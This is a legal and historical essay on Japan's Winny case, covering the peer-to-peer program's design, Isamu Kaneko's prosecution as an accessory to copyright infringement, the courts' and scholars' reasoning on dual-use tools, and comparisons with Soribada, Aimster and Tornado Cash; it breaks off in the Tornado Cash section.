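# Who is liable when software is misused, its maker or its users: the Winny case, file-sharing law and AI developers

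## How Winny worked and why its users' acts could be charged to its author

Winny is a Japanese file-sharing program that Isamu Kaneko, then a research assistant at the University of Tokyo, first released in May 2002. In September 2003 two of its users made video games and films available on the network without permission. Prosecutors charged the two with copyright infringement and later charged Kaneko with helping them. The Kyoto District Court convicted Kaneko in 2006, and the Osaka High Court acquitted him in 2009. The Supreme Court of Japan, in *Case charged for accessoryship to violation of the Copyright Act* (2011), let the acquittal stand because the evidence did not show he had the intent the crime requires.

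The Winny case was Japan's first criminal case against the developer of a file-sharing program, as the lawyer Matsumoto (松本) notes in *ファイル交換ソフトに関する複数関与者の著作権侵害*, an article on who is liable for copyright infringement involving such programs. Winny was a dual-use tool, meaning a product or program with both lawful and unlawful uses. Japanese courts call such tools "value-neutral". The maker of a dual-use tool can rarely control what its users do with it, and usually knows that some of them will do harm. Developers of AI models now also face the question of when the law should hold a maker responsible for what its users do.

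### Sharing files without a central server

On the ordinary web, a server stores files and other computers request copies from it, so the service stops if the server does. In a peer-to-peer network, each computer, known as a peer or node, both requests and supplies files.

The American student Shawn Fanning wrote Napster, an early peer-to-peer service, in 1999. It moved music directly between users' computers, but a company server kept the index of who had which file. Matsumoto explains that a central index makes searching quick but provides little anonymity and creates a single point of failure. The index was also a legal weak point. Napster lost an appeal in February 2001 and shut its sharing service the next month, as Kamiya (神谷, 2015) recounts in *Peer-to-Peer(P2P)技術とファイル共有ソフトの功罪*, a study of the merits and faults of file sharing. Gnutella, which appeared in 2000, had no index. A computer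 looking for a file sent a query to its neighbours, which forwarded it to theirs, for up to seven steps. Searching this way is slower and clogs the network as it grows, but the loss of any single machine can't bring the network down.

In the University of Tokyo lecture *インターネット数理科学第13回*, Fujiwara (藤原, 2007) placed Winny in the generation after Gnutella, together with Freenet. Clarke, Sandberg and colleagues had designed Freenet as a network of identical nodes that pool their storage and relay requests to keep both a file's author and reader anonymous. Kaneko told Winny's testers that the experiment was meant to find out whether Freenet-style sharing could work in practice. He wanted both anonymity and speed, and for speed he wrote Winny as a native Windows program, whereas Freenet ran on Java.

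### One file's path through Winny

To share a video, a user at computer A starts Winny, which connects to other nodes already online. The first time, she has to fetch some node addresses from a website. She chooses an empty folder as her upload folder and copies the video into it. Winny then creates a short record of the file, called a key. According to Fujiwara's lecture, the key holds the file's name, its size, the time of its last update and an identifier, which is a 128-bit hash. A hash is a fixed-length number computed from a file's contents, so two copies of the same video have the same identifier even if their owners name them differently. The key also gives a location to fetch the file from.

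Keys travel separately from files. Nodes exchange keys at regular intervals, and each key expires after a set time. When a user at computer C enters a search term, C sends a query towards the nodes with faster connections. Each node on the route adds any matching keys it holds and forwards the query to a neighbour, until C receives the accumulated list. These nodes also keep copies of the keys, so each search spreads the keys further.

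The user at C can now double-click an entry to start the download. She can also set keywords in advance and have Winny download matching files automatically. A clustering function linked nodes whose users wanted similar files, which shortened the search. Winny also split files into fragments for transfer.

C may receive the file through another computer instead of directly from A. As keys pass between nodes, Winny rewrites the location in some of them, so a key that pointed to A may reach C pointing to B, an unrelated computer in between. C requests the video from B, which obtains it from A, passes it on and keeps an encrypted copy in its cache, a store of files kept for later requests. Kamiya writes that Winny picked the relaying machines at random. B looks like the source to C, although B's owner may not know the video exists.

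When the transfer is complete, C's copy becomes available to others, and its key goes out with the next exchange. The network now holds the video in several places. Cached copies and original uploads look the same to other nodes, so a person who downloads the video cannot tell whether it came from the computer that first released it.

Winny was less anonymous than its reputation suggested, however. The program contained a fixed encryption key, which anyone with a debugger (a tool for inspecting running software) could extract and use to read the traffic as it passed. According to Kamiya, Kaneko explained that the encryption was meant to stop people from spreading modified versions that would slow the network down, and that anonymity did not depend on it. Anonymity depended on the confusion between caches and uploads, which could also be overcome. Analysis software could identify the computers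 that were passing a file on, and sufficiently wide and patient monitoring could find the first one. Koizumi, Ohzahata and Kawashima (2011), in *An analysis of the downloading peer behavior by measuring the file-key information*, refer to their own method for identifying transfers between Winny nodes. The users whom police arrested had typically exposed themselves on bulletin boards, where their posts were easier to trace. Winny 2, the version at issue in the trial, had its own bulletin board, and its design made it easy to find the network address of anyone who opened a discussion there.

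Because of Winny's design, nobody operated the network. Once enough people had installed the program, neither Kaneko nor anyone else could shut the network down.

### The users' offence

Under Japanese law in 2003, a person could lawfully copy a work for private use, even from someone who had no permission to offer it, but offering it without permission was infringement. Winny made each finished download available to others on the network. Justice Takehiko Otani, the only member of the Supreme Court bench who would have convicted Kaneko, counted this among the features that made Winny so easy to use for infringement, because a lawful private download led immediately to an unlawful upload.

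Matsumoto raises the awkward case of someone who uses a single folder for downloads and uploads but only wants to watch a film at home. It is unclear whether she has infringed the author's right to control copying or whether the private-use exception protects her. Matsumoto tentatively leans towards calling it negligent infringement. According to Morita's seminar paper on the judgment, *Winny 事件の検討* (森田, 2010), however, the Kyoto court found that both users in Kaneko's case had deliberately made the files available.

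The users infringed the public transmission right under Article 23(1) of the Copyright Act. It gives authors the exclusive right to send their works to the public, and it expressly includes making a work available for automatic transmission. The infringement is therefore complete as soon as others can fetch the file, whether or not anyone does. Matsumoto explains that a user of a program like Winny can make a file available either by copying it into the upload folder while the program is running and connected, or by starting the program with the file already there.

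Both users did the latter. One downloaded version 2.0β6.47 from Kaneko's site around September 3, 2003, and on September 11 and 12 ran it at home with 25 video games ready for upload. The other obtained version 2.0β6.6 around September 13 and offered two films on September 24 and 25. The maximum penalty at the time was three years' imprisonment with work or a fine of three million yen.

Kaneko had uploaded none of these 27 works. The users who uploaded them were the direct infringers and, in criminal law, the principals, meaning the people who committed the offence. Kaneko could only be secondarily liable, that is, legally responsible for a wrong that someone else commits.

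Secondary liability can be civil or criminal. In a civil case the copyright owner sues for compensation or for an order to stop. In a criminal case the state prosecutes to punish, and must prove the intent that the offence requires. The Japan Times, in *File sharing handle Winny at your own risk* (2009), contrasted Fanning, whom the music industry sued, with Kaneko, who faced criminal charges. Matsumoto's article suggests why copyright owners did not sue over Winny. Pursuing users one at a time is costly, because each infringement is small and the infringer is hard to identify. An order against the developer would achieve nothing, since he could not recall the program, and an individual who had earned no money from it could hardly pay substantial damages. The two kinds of liability need not coincide. Otani thought Kaneko guilty of a crime but acknowledged a possible view that he owed no damages,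 because Winny had contributed only weakly to the infringements.

### What makes someone an accessory

The charge against Kaneko rested on Article 62(1) of the Penal Code, which makes a person who aids a principal an accessory. The Copyright Act has no general provision on aiding, and the defence argued that, apart from one special provision, the Act was never meant to reach people who merely supply technology. The Kyoto court disagreed. It held that Article 8 of the Penal Code extends the rule on accessories to offences in other statutes unless those statutes provide otherwise, as Kojima (小島, 2008) reports in a note on the judgment, *ファイル交換ソフトWinnyの開発・提供を行った者が著作権法違反幇助罪に問われた事例*.

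A Supreme Court judgment of 1949 defined an accessory as someone who, meaning to contribute to another person's crime, gives tangible or intangible aid that makes the crime easier to commit. The 2011 decision restated this definition in terms that can be divided into four elements.

There must be an act that makes the crime easier. Supplying a tool can qualify, and so can encouragement.

The aid must have had some causal effect on the crime. In Morita's summary, the Kyoto court found that Winny helped the users physically, by giving them the means to distribute their files, and mentally, because they believed it would keep them anonymous. The aid need not be indispensable. Otani observed that the users could have turned to other programs, such as WinMX, but did not think that this cleared Kaneko.

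The accessory must have intent, which under the Japanese courts' formula means that he knew his act might help someone commit a crime, accepted that risk and went ahead. He need not want the crime to happen or know who will commit it. Kaneko's lawyers argued that one can aid only a specific person, but both lower courts rejected the argument.

Finally, the principal must have committed the crime. An author who releases a program fully expecting people to infringe copyright with it is not an accessory until someone does. The uploads of September 2003 met this requirement, which is why the case against Kaneko had to begin with two of his users.

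### The hardware seller and the burglar

Taken literally, these elements cover many ordinary people. The standard example is a hardware seller who sells a screwdriver to a customer he knows is planning a burglary, and the customer uses it to break in. The seller has aided the burglary under these elements, because the sale made it easier, he perceived and accepted this, and the burglary took place. Yet all he did was make an ordinary sale, which would have been innocent with any other customer.

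Criminal lawyers call this the problem of neutral acts, ordinary acts that happen to help someone commit a crime. According to *再論 Winny事件* (Itayama 板山, 2026), a recent re-examination of the case, the debate goes back to nineteenth-century Germany, and the German scholar Günther Jakobs introduced the screwdriver example in 1977. Exempting everyday goods altogether would go too far, as a commentary that Matsumoto quotes illustrates with a kitchen knife. The knife's manufacturer is not normally guilty when a buyer kills with it, but nobody disputes the guilt of a person who knowingly hands one to someone setting out to commit murder. Punishing every knowing sale would also go too far, since shopkeepers would have to refuse ordinary goods whenever they had a hint that a customer was planning a crime. Scholars have proposed several competing tests for the cases in between.

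Kaneko's case was harder than the shopkeeper's because he posted his program on a website where anyone could take it, instead of dealing with particular people. Toyota (豊田, 2012) examines this difference in *幇助犯における「線引き」の問題について*, an article on where to draw the line in accessory liability. With a single buyer, a court can look at that sale alone and examine what the seller knew about the buyer, but a public release reaches lawful and unlawful users in one act. The author plainly aids no crime if all the users want the program for lawful purposes and use it lawfully. Hardly anyone would deny that he aids crime if he knows that all of them want it for crime and use it that way. Real programs fall between these extremes, so in Toyota's view a court has to consider the whole pattern of use and decide where to draw the line.

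The author's knowledge also differs from that of the hardware seller, who knows one man's plan. The author of a popular program doesn't know any particular user's plan, but can be almost certain that somebody among thousands of users will misuse it. If that were enough to count as perceiving and accepting, the author of nearly any widely used program would become an accessory the first time a user broke the law with it.

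Looking at the whole pattern of use avoids that result, but it is hard to reconcile with the usual understanding of aiding, as Toyota concedes. An accessory is liable for a particular crime by a particular principal. Winny was just as useful to the man with the 25 video games whether a tenth or nine tenths of the other users were infringing. A court that makes Kaneko's guilt depend on what those other users were doing therefore needs a justification beyond the usual understanding of aiding.

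## The prosecution of Isamu Kaneko, 2002 to 2011

### The releases

Kaneko announced his project on April 1, 2002, on 2channel, an anonymous Japanese bulletin board where users were discussing what should follow the file-sharing program WinMX. Police had arrested people for infringing copyright with WinMX. According to the Osaka High Court (2009), Kaneko was unhappy about the arrests and said he would write a program like Freenet, with strong anonymity, for 2channel's users.

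Kaneko put the first trial version of Winny on his website on May 6, 2002, and released improved versions as testers on 2channel reported faults and made suggestions. He released version 1.00, the first official version, on December 30, 2002, and version 1.14, the last of the series, on April 5, 2003. Four days later he started on Winny 2, which he meant as a large bulletin board that would run without a central server, and he released its first trial version on May 5. The Supreme Court of Japan later treated this change of aim as a sign that he was mainly interested in technical questions. But Winny 2 shared files in almost the same way as Winny 1, so people could still use it for file sharing and ignore the bulletin board.

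On his site and in a text file that came with the program, Kaneko asked users not to exchange illegal files. On October 3, 2002, he reminded testers that distributing other people's works without permission was illegal. Eleven days later he described a scheme for changing the encryption from one node to the next, which he hoped to develop into a way to charge everyone who downloaded a file.

He was blunter in private emails to his sister, which Morita summarises. He wrote that anything that spreads quickly can usually be misused, and that such programs spread without advertising. He thought that merely writing one was no problem, but that an author who openly advertised the misuse would be in trouble. The emails make it harder to take the warnings at face value, because they show that he had thought about what an author could safely say in public, but they do not show that he wanted the misuse.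 He also told his sister that a technology is separate from what people do with it, which is close to what his lawyers later argued in court.

### The police investigation

In September 2003 the two users each downloaded a new version of Winny from Kaneko's site and put their files on the network. The first user's 25 games included *Super Mario Advance*, and the second user's films were *A Beautiful Mind* and *Unbreakable*.

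The police identified both men by downloading from them. In the first case, they set their computer to connect only to the suspect's machine, downloaded what he was sharing and unpacked 57 games. In the second, they were watching an unknown person who ran Winny on two computers over two internet lines. They downloaded both films over one of the lines and traced it to an account in the name of someone who lived with him. Kyoto police arrested the two men on November 27, 2003, according to Matsunawa's article on the trial, *Winny裁判(著作権侵害幇助事件)について* (松縄, 2009).

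Kaneko's lawyers later attacked this evidence too, since he could be guilty only if the two users were. When the police examined the men's computers on the day of the arrests, neither the games nor the films were on the hard disks. The lawyers suggested that the computers had merely relayed the files. In the second case, the account and port numbers also did not match. The High Court attributed the mismatch to the police having examined only one of the second user's two computers, and probably not the one they had downloaded from. It rejected the relaying theory largely because both users had testified and admitted what they did. Those admissions mattered because the police, by limiting their own connections, could establish which machine had sent them the files, but not whether that machine had just obtained them from another.

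On the day of the arrests, the police also inspected Kaneko's home as part of the case against the first user and questioned him for about three hours. By his own account at trial, he offered to write a pledge to stop developing Winny. An assistant inspector gave him a model text to copy. He copied part of it, objected to what it said, and changed the last four lines before signing. He later emailed the second user's lawyer to say that he had closed his site and given the pledge voluntarily, and that he had always planned to stop if the authorities asked.

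The police also wrote up a statement that day, recording admissions by Kaneko about his state of mind when he distributed Winny. They had questioned him as a witness, without telling him of his right to silence. On December 26, 2003, they searched his home again, this time with him as the suspect, and seized computers, software and magazines. The High Court concluded that they must already have been considering a case against him in November. It held that they had in substance violated his right to silence, and it excluded the statement, which the Kyoto court had relied on in convicting him.

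The High Court accepted his other statements as voluntary, although the defence said investigators had obtained them by deception and threats. Kaneko testified that, after arguing with the officer over the word "aiding", he signed the December statement partly because he had been up all night and wanted to go home. He also said he had thought the document was unimportant and had basically trusted the police.

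### Arrest and indictment

Kyoto police arrested Kaneko on May 10, 2004. He cooperated with prosecutors at first, but from May 13 he refused to sign statements. He said one reason was that a prosecutor had stood up that day, pointed at him and shouted.

Neither the High Court nor the Supreme Court gave the date of the indictment, which must fall between the arrest and the opening of the trial on September 1, 2004. Asiajin's *Winny trial goes High Court* (2009), by an organiser of Kaneko's support campaign, dates the indictment to May 31 and his release on bail to June 1. Those dates are plausible, but the same article dates the arrest a day too early and Winny's first release a month too late.

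Prosecutors charged Kaneko as an accessory to the two users' infringements. In a 1994 case, the Osaka District Court had held a karaoke bar's manager responsible as the principal for his customers' unlicensed singing, because he controlled the singing and profited from it. Kojima concludes that the same reasoning could not have made Kaneko a principal, since he had no part in individual file exchanges and took no money at any stage.

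At the time, this offence could be prosecuted only if the copyright owner had filed a criminal complaint. Universal filed a complaint against the second user on November 11, 2003, and Disney did so on December 4. The defence objected that nobody had validly complained about Kaneko. Five of the game companies had complained about the unnamed person distributing Winny, but they asked for his punishment only if the investigation made his state of mind clear. The High Court saw no need to decide whether a conditional complaint was valid, because under Japanese procedure a complaint against one participant in a crime covers the others.

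The arrest divided opinion among both computer scientists and lawyers. IPSJ Magazine (2004) reported that the Information Processing Society of Japan and a society for internet law each had members on both sides. The two societies held a public workshop in Tokyo on June 28, 2004, which filled a hall with more than 300 seats. The speakers included Toshimitsu Dan, a lawyer who became a leading member of Kaneko's defence. Supporters also set up a defence fund, which had collected 16 million yen by early 2009, according to Asiajin.

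### The trial in Kyoto

Kaneko pleaded not guilty when the trial opened. Prosecutors said he had written Winny to destroy the copyright system and had encouraged people to copy works unlawfully. They could point to his criticism of how the content industry made its money. In an article he posted on the Winny 2 site after the September downloads, he wrote that nobody could eliminate technology like Freenet from the internet. In his view, the real trouble came from sellers still relying on an old way of collecting money when people expected information to be free, and not from copying.

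Kaneko predicted that the existing business would fail, and the Kyoto court found that he hoped a new one would replace it. The charging scheme of October 2002 suggests that he wanted authors to be paid, but in a different way. The Kyoto court did not accept that he had actively sought to spread infringement across the internet. The Supreme Court also rejected this alleged purpose, and even Justice Otani, who thought Kaneko guilty, agreed with the majority on this point.

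The defence's most ambitious argument was that the Copyright Act rules out punishing indirect help of this kind. Article 120-2 of the Act punishes people who supply the public with devices or programs whose only function is to defeat technical protection against copying. The lawyers argued that parliament had thereby identified the only form of supplying technology that deserved punishment. In effect, they said that parliament would not have needed such a narrow offence if the Penal Code's general rule on accessories already covered everyone who supplied a tool to infringers.

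Some scholars found this persuasive. Kojima cites the law professor Azuma (東), who pointed out that the Act also had a separate offence for letting the public use automatic copying machines. Azuma thought that a statute that specifically punishes certain kinds of help probably excludes punishment for other kinds.

Kojima answers that parliament needed a separate copying-machine offence because the general rule on accessories does not cover the machine's owner. A customer who copies a work for private use commits no crime, so the owner has no principal to assist. Winny's two users had no such exemption, so the general rule could apply to a person who helped them. This explains the copying-machine provision well, but it explains less well why parliament limited Article 120-2 to programs with no other function, and Kojima does not deal with that provision separately. Both lower courts reasoned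 more briefly and declined to infer any exclusion from the special offences.

The defence lawyers argued that one can aid only a particular person. They said that someone who addresses an unknown public cannot tell how people will take his words or how these might lead to a crime, and that he has no relationship of trust with the offender. Kojima thinks the Kyoto court's rejection of this argument follows from older case law, since Japan's highest court had held in 1935 that a person who aids a crime indirectly need not know who will carry it out. But the 1935 ruling does not fully defeat the argument, because an accessory who does not know the offender's name may still know of a definite plan, and Kaneko knew of none.

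Finally, the defence denied that Winny had objectively promoted the two offences at all, and the court rejected this too.

On December 13, 2006, the Kyoto District Court convicted Kaneko and fined him 1.5 million yen. It found that he had known people were widely using Winny to infringe copyright and had accepted this when he released the two versions. Prosecutors had asked for a year in prison. The lawyer Ogawa (小川, 2010) wrote in a commentary on the case, *デュアルユース・ソフトウェアの提供行為が幇助犯となるための要件*, that so light a sentence was close in substance to an acquittal.

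In a statement that day, published in English in *Winny comments from Shinji Yamane and Isamu Kaneko* (Ito, 2006), Kaneko said that he had warned users repeatedly and did not know what more he could have done. He worried most that other developers would avoid useful work for fear of becoming accessories to crime. Shinji Yamane, who led the Japanese branch of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, complained that the court had convicted Kaneko despite accepting that he was not malicious, which left developers unsure what conduct was criminal. Yamane said that more than 400,000 nodes were still running Winny three years after Kaneko had stopped work on it.

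### The appeals

Kaneko appealed his conviction, and prosecutors appealed the sentence. At the High Court hearing in January 2009, his lawyers compared him to carmakers, who are not punished when drivers speed, according to The Japan Times' *File share developer appeals penalty* (2009). Prosecutors still maintained that he had set out to destroy the copyright system and again asked for a prison sentence.

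The comparison with cars helps the defence in one respect, because a carmaker also knows that some buyers will break the law. It is weaker against the prosecutors' evidence of how people were using Winny when Kaneko released the two versions, and of what he knew about that use. A carmaker would be in a similar position only if unlawful driving made up a large share of the use of its cars and it kept supplying them knowing this.

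The Osaka High Court acquitted Kaneko on October 8, 2009, because he had not recommended Winny to the public solely or mainly for infringement. Prosecutors appealed, and the Third Petty Bench of the Supreme Court dismissed their appeal by four votes to one on December 19, 2011, more than seven and a half years after his arrest. The majority thought the High Court had defined the crime too narrowly by requiring a recommendation, but upheld the acquittal because the evidence did not prove Kaneko's intent.

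In the 2011 decision, Otani criticized the authorities most sharply, saying that the police and prosecutors had "acted too hastily". They had begun a compulsory investigation before any author or other rights holder had complained to Kaneko, and before anyone had officially warned the providers of file-sharing software in general. They had then prosecuted him on the assumption, which Otani did not share, that he meant to spread infringement. Otani thought the authorities should be slow to use the criminal law against people for supplying technology, because immediate prosecution could discourage development in other fields too.

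The order of events supports him. Soon after the police first approached Kaneko, and months before they arrested him, he closed his site and promised to stop, so the arrest was not needed to keep him from releasing new versions. An earlier warning might have had the same effect before the September offences. But it could not have withdrawn the copies already in circulation. The game companies' complaints also show that some rights holders wanted the distributor punished if he was found to have had the necessary intent.

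Otani thought Kaneko was guilty despite the haste. He wrote that a developer who offers a technology to everyone without limit has a responsibility to consider the harm it may do as a side effect. In sentencing, he would have taken into account the site's prompt closure and the fact that Kaneko had not sought a profit.

### Kaneko's later life

Kaneko continued to work on peer-to-peer technology during and after the case. In October 2005, during the Kyoto trial, he published a book explaining how Winny worked. He was a founder and chief innovation officer of Skeed, a distributed computing company in Tokyo, according to The Bridge's *Inventor of Japanese P2P file-sharing software passes away at age 42*. He returned to the University of Tokyo as a project assistant professor at its Information Technology Center.

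Kaneko died of a heart attack on July 6, 2013, at the age of 42, about eighteen months after the Supreme Court's decision. WIDE's *Lamenting the loss of Dr. Isamu Kaneko* (2013), a notice by a Japanese internet research group, called him a pioneer and said that his difficulties had brought him new supporters, who helped him start again.

Yusaku Matsumoto directed a feature film of the case, *Winny* (2023), with Masahiro Higashide as Kaneko and Takahiro Miura as his lawyer Dan. The Reel Bits' *Winny [Japan Cuts 2023]* (2023), a review, placed the case in a period of public and media panic over the internet. In its description of the film, Apple TV asks whether the police should arrest the craftsman who made a knife used in a murder. The Kyoto court and Otani were troubled that Kaneko kept releasing new versions when he knew that more and more people were using the program to infringe copyright.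 The question about the knife leaves this out, which makes it easy to answer in his favour.

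## The view that knowledge of widespread misuse is enough

By September 2003 Kaneko had been releasing versions of Winny for sixteen months, and he knew that a growing number of people were using it to infringe copyright. He could have stopped at any point, as he did when the police came in November. He was convicted on the view that a maker is liable for helping people misuse his tool if he knows that misuse is widespread and supplies the tool anyway, even if he would rather they didn't misuse it.

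Several good arguments support this view. Japanese law already punishes a person who knowingly gives a murderer a weapon, even without wanting the murder, so it would be odd to excuse someone who knowingly equips thousands of lesser offenders. When everyone already knows that a program is being misused, its author cannot argue, as a seller of ordinary goods can, that he must be free to supply people without investigating them. And if the law required proof that he wanted or encouraged infringement, courts would have to acquit an author who clearly foresaw the harm but kept quiet about it.

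### The Kyoto District Court's test

The Kyoto court began by agreeing with the defence that Winny's technology was neutral whatever Kaneko's reason for writing it, and that the law on accessories should not make every supply of such technology a crime. The court held that whether supplying it was unlawful depended on how people actually used the technology, what the supplier knew about that use, and his attitude when he supplied it.

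The court found that much of what people exchanged with programs like Winny was copyrighted material. Magazines and websites were describing Winny as a safe way to infringe copyright, and its convenience had made it popular. Kaneko knew this from the same magazines and websites. According to Morita, the court also found that he accepted the infringing use, hoped that its spread would lead to a new business model, and felt that he could not do this openly.

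The court accepted that Kaneko had developed Winny to test a technology, and it took account of his warnings and of the program's "ignore filter", which let users screen out unwanted files. But it held that an author can release a program for a technical purpose and still accept that people will commit crimes with it.

Toyota objected that this test confuses what Kaneko did with what he thought. According to Kojima, Toyota held that a supplier's knowledge and purpose belong to the separate element of intent and cannot make the act of supplying unlawful. Kojima also notes that the court made hardly any separate finding of intent and relied on its discussion of attitude instead. This leaves the third factor unclear. If "attitude" means only accepting the misuse, it is the ordinary requirement of intent. If it means more, the court did not explain what, and it is hard to see why hoping for a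 new business model should count against anyone.

Toyota would still have convicted Kaneko. His test is whether the help has a special fit with the principal's crime. He thought an anonymity function had that fit when people were widely using file-sharing software to infringe copyright. Another scholar, Ishii, saw no need for special rules on neutral acts. He thought it was enough that Winny helped users hide their tracks, which made their offences more likely to succeed.

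Sonoda, by contrast, argued that when the products of everyday work can also be used for crime, the law should require definite knowledge, not just acceptance of a risk. Kojima replied that Kaneko did have definite knowledge, because he was certain that some users would infringe. But the author of any popular program can be certain of that, so Kojima's reasoning would apply to all of them. If Winny differed from a web browser, the difference was in how much of its use was unlawful.

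Kojima also compares the judgment with two earlier cases about ordinary business. In 1990 the Tokyo High Court convicted a printer who produced an advertising booklet for the operators of a call-girl business. The court said printing is no excuse once the elements of aiding are present, even if the printer earns nothing extra from the crime. In 1994 the Kumamoto District Court acquitted a man who bought cheap diesel oil knowing that the sellers did not intend to hand over the tax on it. The court reasoned that he was only pursuing his own trade and did not intend to help them.

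The printer's case supports the knowledge view, but the diesel case is harder to reconcile with it. Kojima reads the diesel case as an ordinary finding that the buyer lacked intent. Yet the buyer knew about the evasion and went ahead, which is normally enough to count as perceiving and accepting it. So at least one court required more than knowledge before treating a trader as an accessory.

### Justice Otani's dissent

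Otani's dissent from the Supreme Court of Japan's 2011 decision gives a more careful version of the same view. He agreed with the majority that a general possibility of misuse is not enough. Supplying software becomes unlawful only when there is "a specific and higher level of probability" that users will infringe with it.

He considered this probability both for an individual user and for users as a group. For an individual, a court should ask how easily the program can be used to infringe, whether its features tempt people to do so, and whether anything holds them back. For the group, it should ask how likely it is that at least one user will infringe, which depends on how many people can get the program and on what terms. Existing misuse also matters, because each further release adds to a danger that has already materialised.

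The probability that someone in a group of users will infringe cannot limit liability by itself. If each of *n* users independently has a probability *p* of infringing, the chance that at least one infringes is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 10,000 users and a *p* of one in a thousand, that chance is above 99.99 percent. Any real limit in Otani's test must therefore come from the program's features and from how people are already using it.

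Otani thought Winny met the test. It could download from several computers at once and fetch files automatically, it turned private downloads into uploads, and it hid where files came from. He thought these features made infringement so easy and tempting that they encouraged it despite the warning on the site. Anyone could download the program at any time without asking permission. About 40 percent of the files on the network were unauthorised copies, according to the estimate the judges used.

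The argument from temptation is the weakest of these. The Osaka High Court had found that most of the same features protected private communication, made searches and transfers more efficient or reduced the load on the network. Otani did not deny this and called the program's usefulness and its danger two sides of the same coin. Good design makes nearly every use of a program easier, including unlawful ones, so a court can learn little from the features until it knows how people are using them.

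Otani held that intent required Kaneko to have perceived and accepted the high probability of misuse, since that probability is part of what makes the act unlawful. Kaneko did not have to know who would infringe, recommend infringement or wish for it. The majority accepted that the probability was high but did not think the evidence proved that Kaneko knew it. Otani thought it did, because a developer knows his own program's features and how he distributes it, and Kaneko did not need an exact percentage to perceive that infringement had gone well beyond isolated cases. Otani also thought that Kaneko accepted this probability by continuing to release new versions. He saw Kaneko as a researcher devoted to the benefits of his work and careless of its side effects, but did not think this showed a lack of awareness.

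The majority treated Kaneko's warnings as evidence in his favour. Otani counted them against him, inferring that he posted them because he saw the risk. Otani agreed that the warnings showed Kaneko did not want infringement, but a person can accept a result he does not want. After posting the warnings, Kaneko kept supplying the program and did nothing to curb the misuse.

This is persuasive up to a point. A warning shows that the developer has thought of the danger, but not that he thought misuse highly probable, because careful developers also warn against remote dangers. If courts gave such warnings much weight as evidence of guilt, lawyers would have to advise developers to leave them out. Otani's argument avoids this difficulty only because it relies mainly on the continued releases. Even then, he did not say what check Kaneko should have adopted or what it would have cost.

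Otani also considered whether the law should excuse Kaneko altogether because his purpose was legitimate and his way of developing software reasonable. He decided it should not, even though Winny contributed only weakly to any single infringement. Anyone could obtain the program, and it was so open to misuse that it was likely to lead to a great many infringements, a risk he thought society could not overlook. He declined to weigh Winny's usefulness against this risk, saying that he had already taken that usefulness into account when assessing the probability of misuse.

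That last step is doubtful, because the probability of misuse reflects how much of a program's use is unlawful, not how valuable the lawful use is. Two programs with the same share of misuse would be treated the same even if hospitals depended on one and hardly anyone needed the other. Morita cites a rival proposal by the criminal lawyer Hayashi, who would weigh usefulness against danger directly, both when the author supplies the program and when the harm occurs. Morita applies this test to Winny and still finds that the danger outweighed the usefulness.

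Otani treated the lack of a profit motive, the prompt closure of the site and the haste of the prosecution as reasons for a lighter sentence. In his view, they did not change what Kaneko had known when he released the program.

### Soribada and Aimster

South Korea's Supreme Court went further than Otani in a 2007 criminal case over Soribada, a music-sharing program. According to *Supreme Court Decision 2005Do872, December 14, 2007*, an entry in WILMap, a Stanford database on the liability of online services, the court found that Soribada had aided its subscribers' crimes. It held that aiding covers every direct or indirect act that facilitates copyright infringement, and that recklessness is enough. The person who aids need not know when or where the infringement will happen, which work it will involve or who will commit it.

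As summarised, the ruling does not require the high probability of misuse that Otani did. But the facts were worse for these defendants than for Kaneko. The case concerned the original Soribada, which used a central server, so its operators had a continuing part in their users' exchanges. Kaneko had no part in his users' exchanges after they downloaded his program.

The Korean courts had not always taken so broad a view. Park, a judge at the Daegu District Court, wrote that an earlier appeal ruling in the criminal case had drawn on the US Supreme Court's 1984 *Sony* decision, which protected the makers of video recorders because the machines had substantial non-infringing uses. Kim (2014) discusses Soribada and Winny together as examples of help through neutral acts and proposes a new standard for limiting punishment. The Korean Supreme Court has since extended liability to linking. In September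 2021 it overruled its own precedent in a case about a site that linked to pirated television programmes (WIPO, 2025). According to the Asia Business Daily's *Sharing Links for Illegal Movie and Drama Replays*, the new rule is that merely posting links to infringing content is aiding.

A maker might try to avoid liability under this view by arranging not to know about the misuse. John Deep ran Aimster, an American file-sharing service whose server searched its users' computers and matched requests with files. The software encrypted everything the users sent each other. In a civil case that reached a federal appeals court in 2003, Deep argued that he therefore could not know what they were copying.

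Writing for a unanimous court in *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation*, Posner (2003) rejected the argument. "Willful blindness is knowledge, in copyright law," he wrote, meaning that a person who strongly suspects wrongdoing and takes steps to avoid learning more is treated as knowing about it. He compared Deep to a drug trafficker who pretended to be busy under the hood of his car while others made the delivery. Without such a doctrine, a knowledge rule would give the most protection to developers who checked least on how their software was used. Posner added that encryption protects privacy and does not by itself make its supplier liable.

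The doctrine has little bearing on Kaneko's case. He had no server that let him watch his users, and the evidence suggests that he read about the misuse rather than avoiding news of it.

Posner ruled against Aimster, but he rejected the record companies' argument that a service is liable once it knows that people are using it to infringe. He rejected this as firmly as Deep's claim that any possible lawful use gives immunity. He pointed to the criminal law on aiding, under which a shop owner who sells slinky dresses does not aid prostitution, even if he knows which customers are prostitutes, but the owner of a massage parlour does if he knows that his staff sell only sex. Courts therefore need some estimate of how much of a service's use is lawful.

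Aimster resembled the massage parlour. It had produced no evidence that anyone had ever used the service lawfully, which Princeton CITP's *Aimster Loses* also noted. Aimster's tutorial used only copyrighted music as examples, and for $4.95 a month members of its club could download the 40 most popular songs with one click. Posner was reviewing a preliminary injunction, so he had to decide only who was likely to win at trial.

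Posner added a condition that Otani did not for services with a real mixture of uses. If the infringing use is substantial, the provider can still avoid liability by showing that eliminating or greatly reducing that use would be disproportionately costly. Kaneko could have argued that his network had no central point where he could block anything, though a court might have answered that he had designed it that way. American courts have continued to argue over when knowledge is enough, most recently in the Cox litigation over infringement by an internet provider's subscribers.

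### The prosecution of Roman Storm

The US case against Roman Storm raises the issue again in criminal law. Storm co-founded Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency "mixer". Payments on a public blockchain are visible, but they pass between pseudonymous addresses, as Foley & Lardner's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers* explains. A mixer pools many people's deposits and lets them withdraw to new addresses, which makes it hard to trace who paid whom. Like Winny, it has both lawful and unlawful uses. According to DL News' *Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm faces retrial*, the US Treasury acknowledged in 2026 that people can use mixers for legitimate financial privacy.

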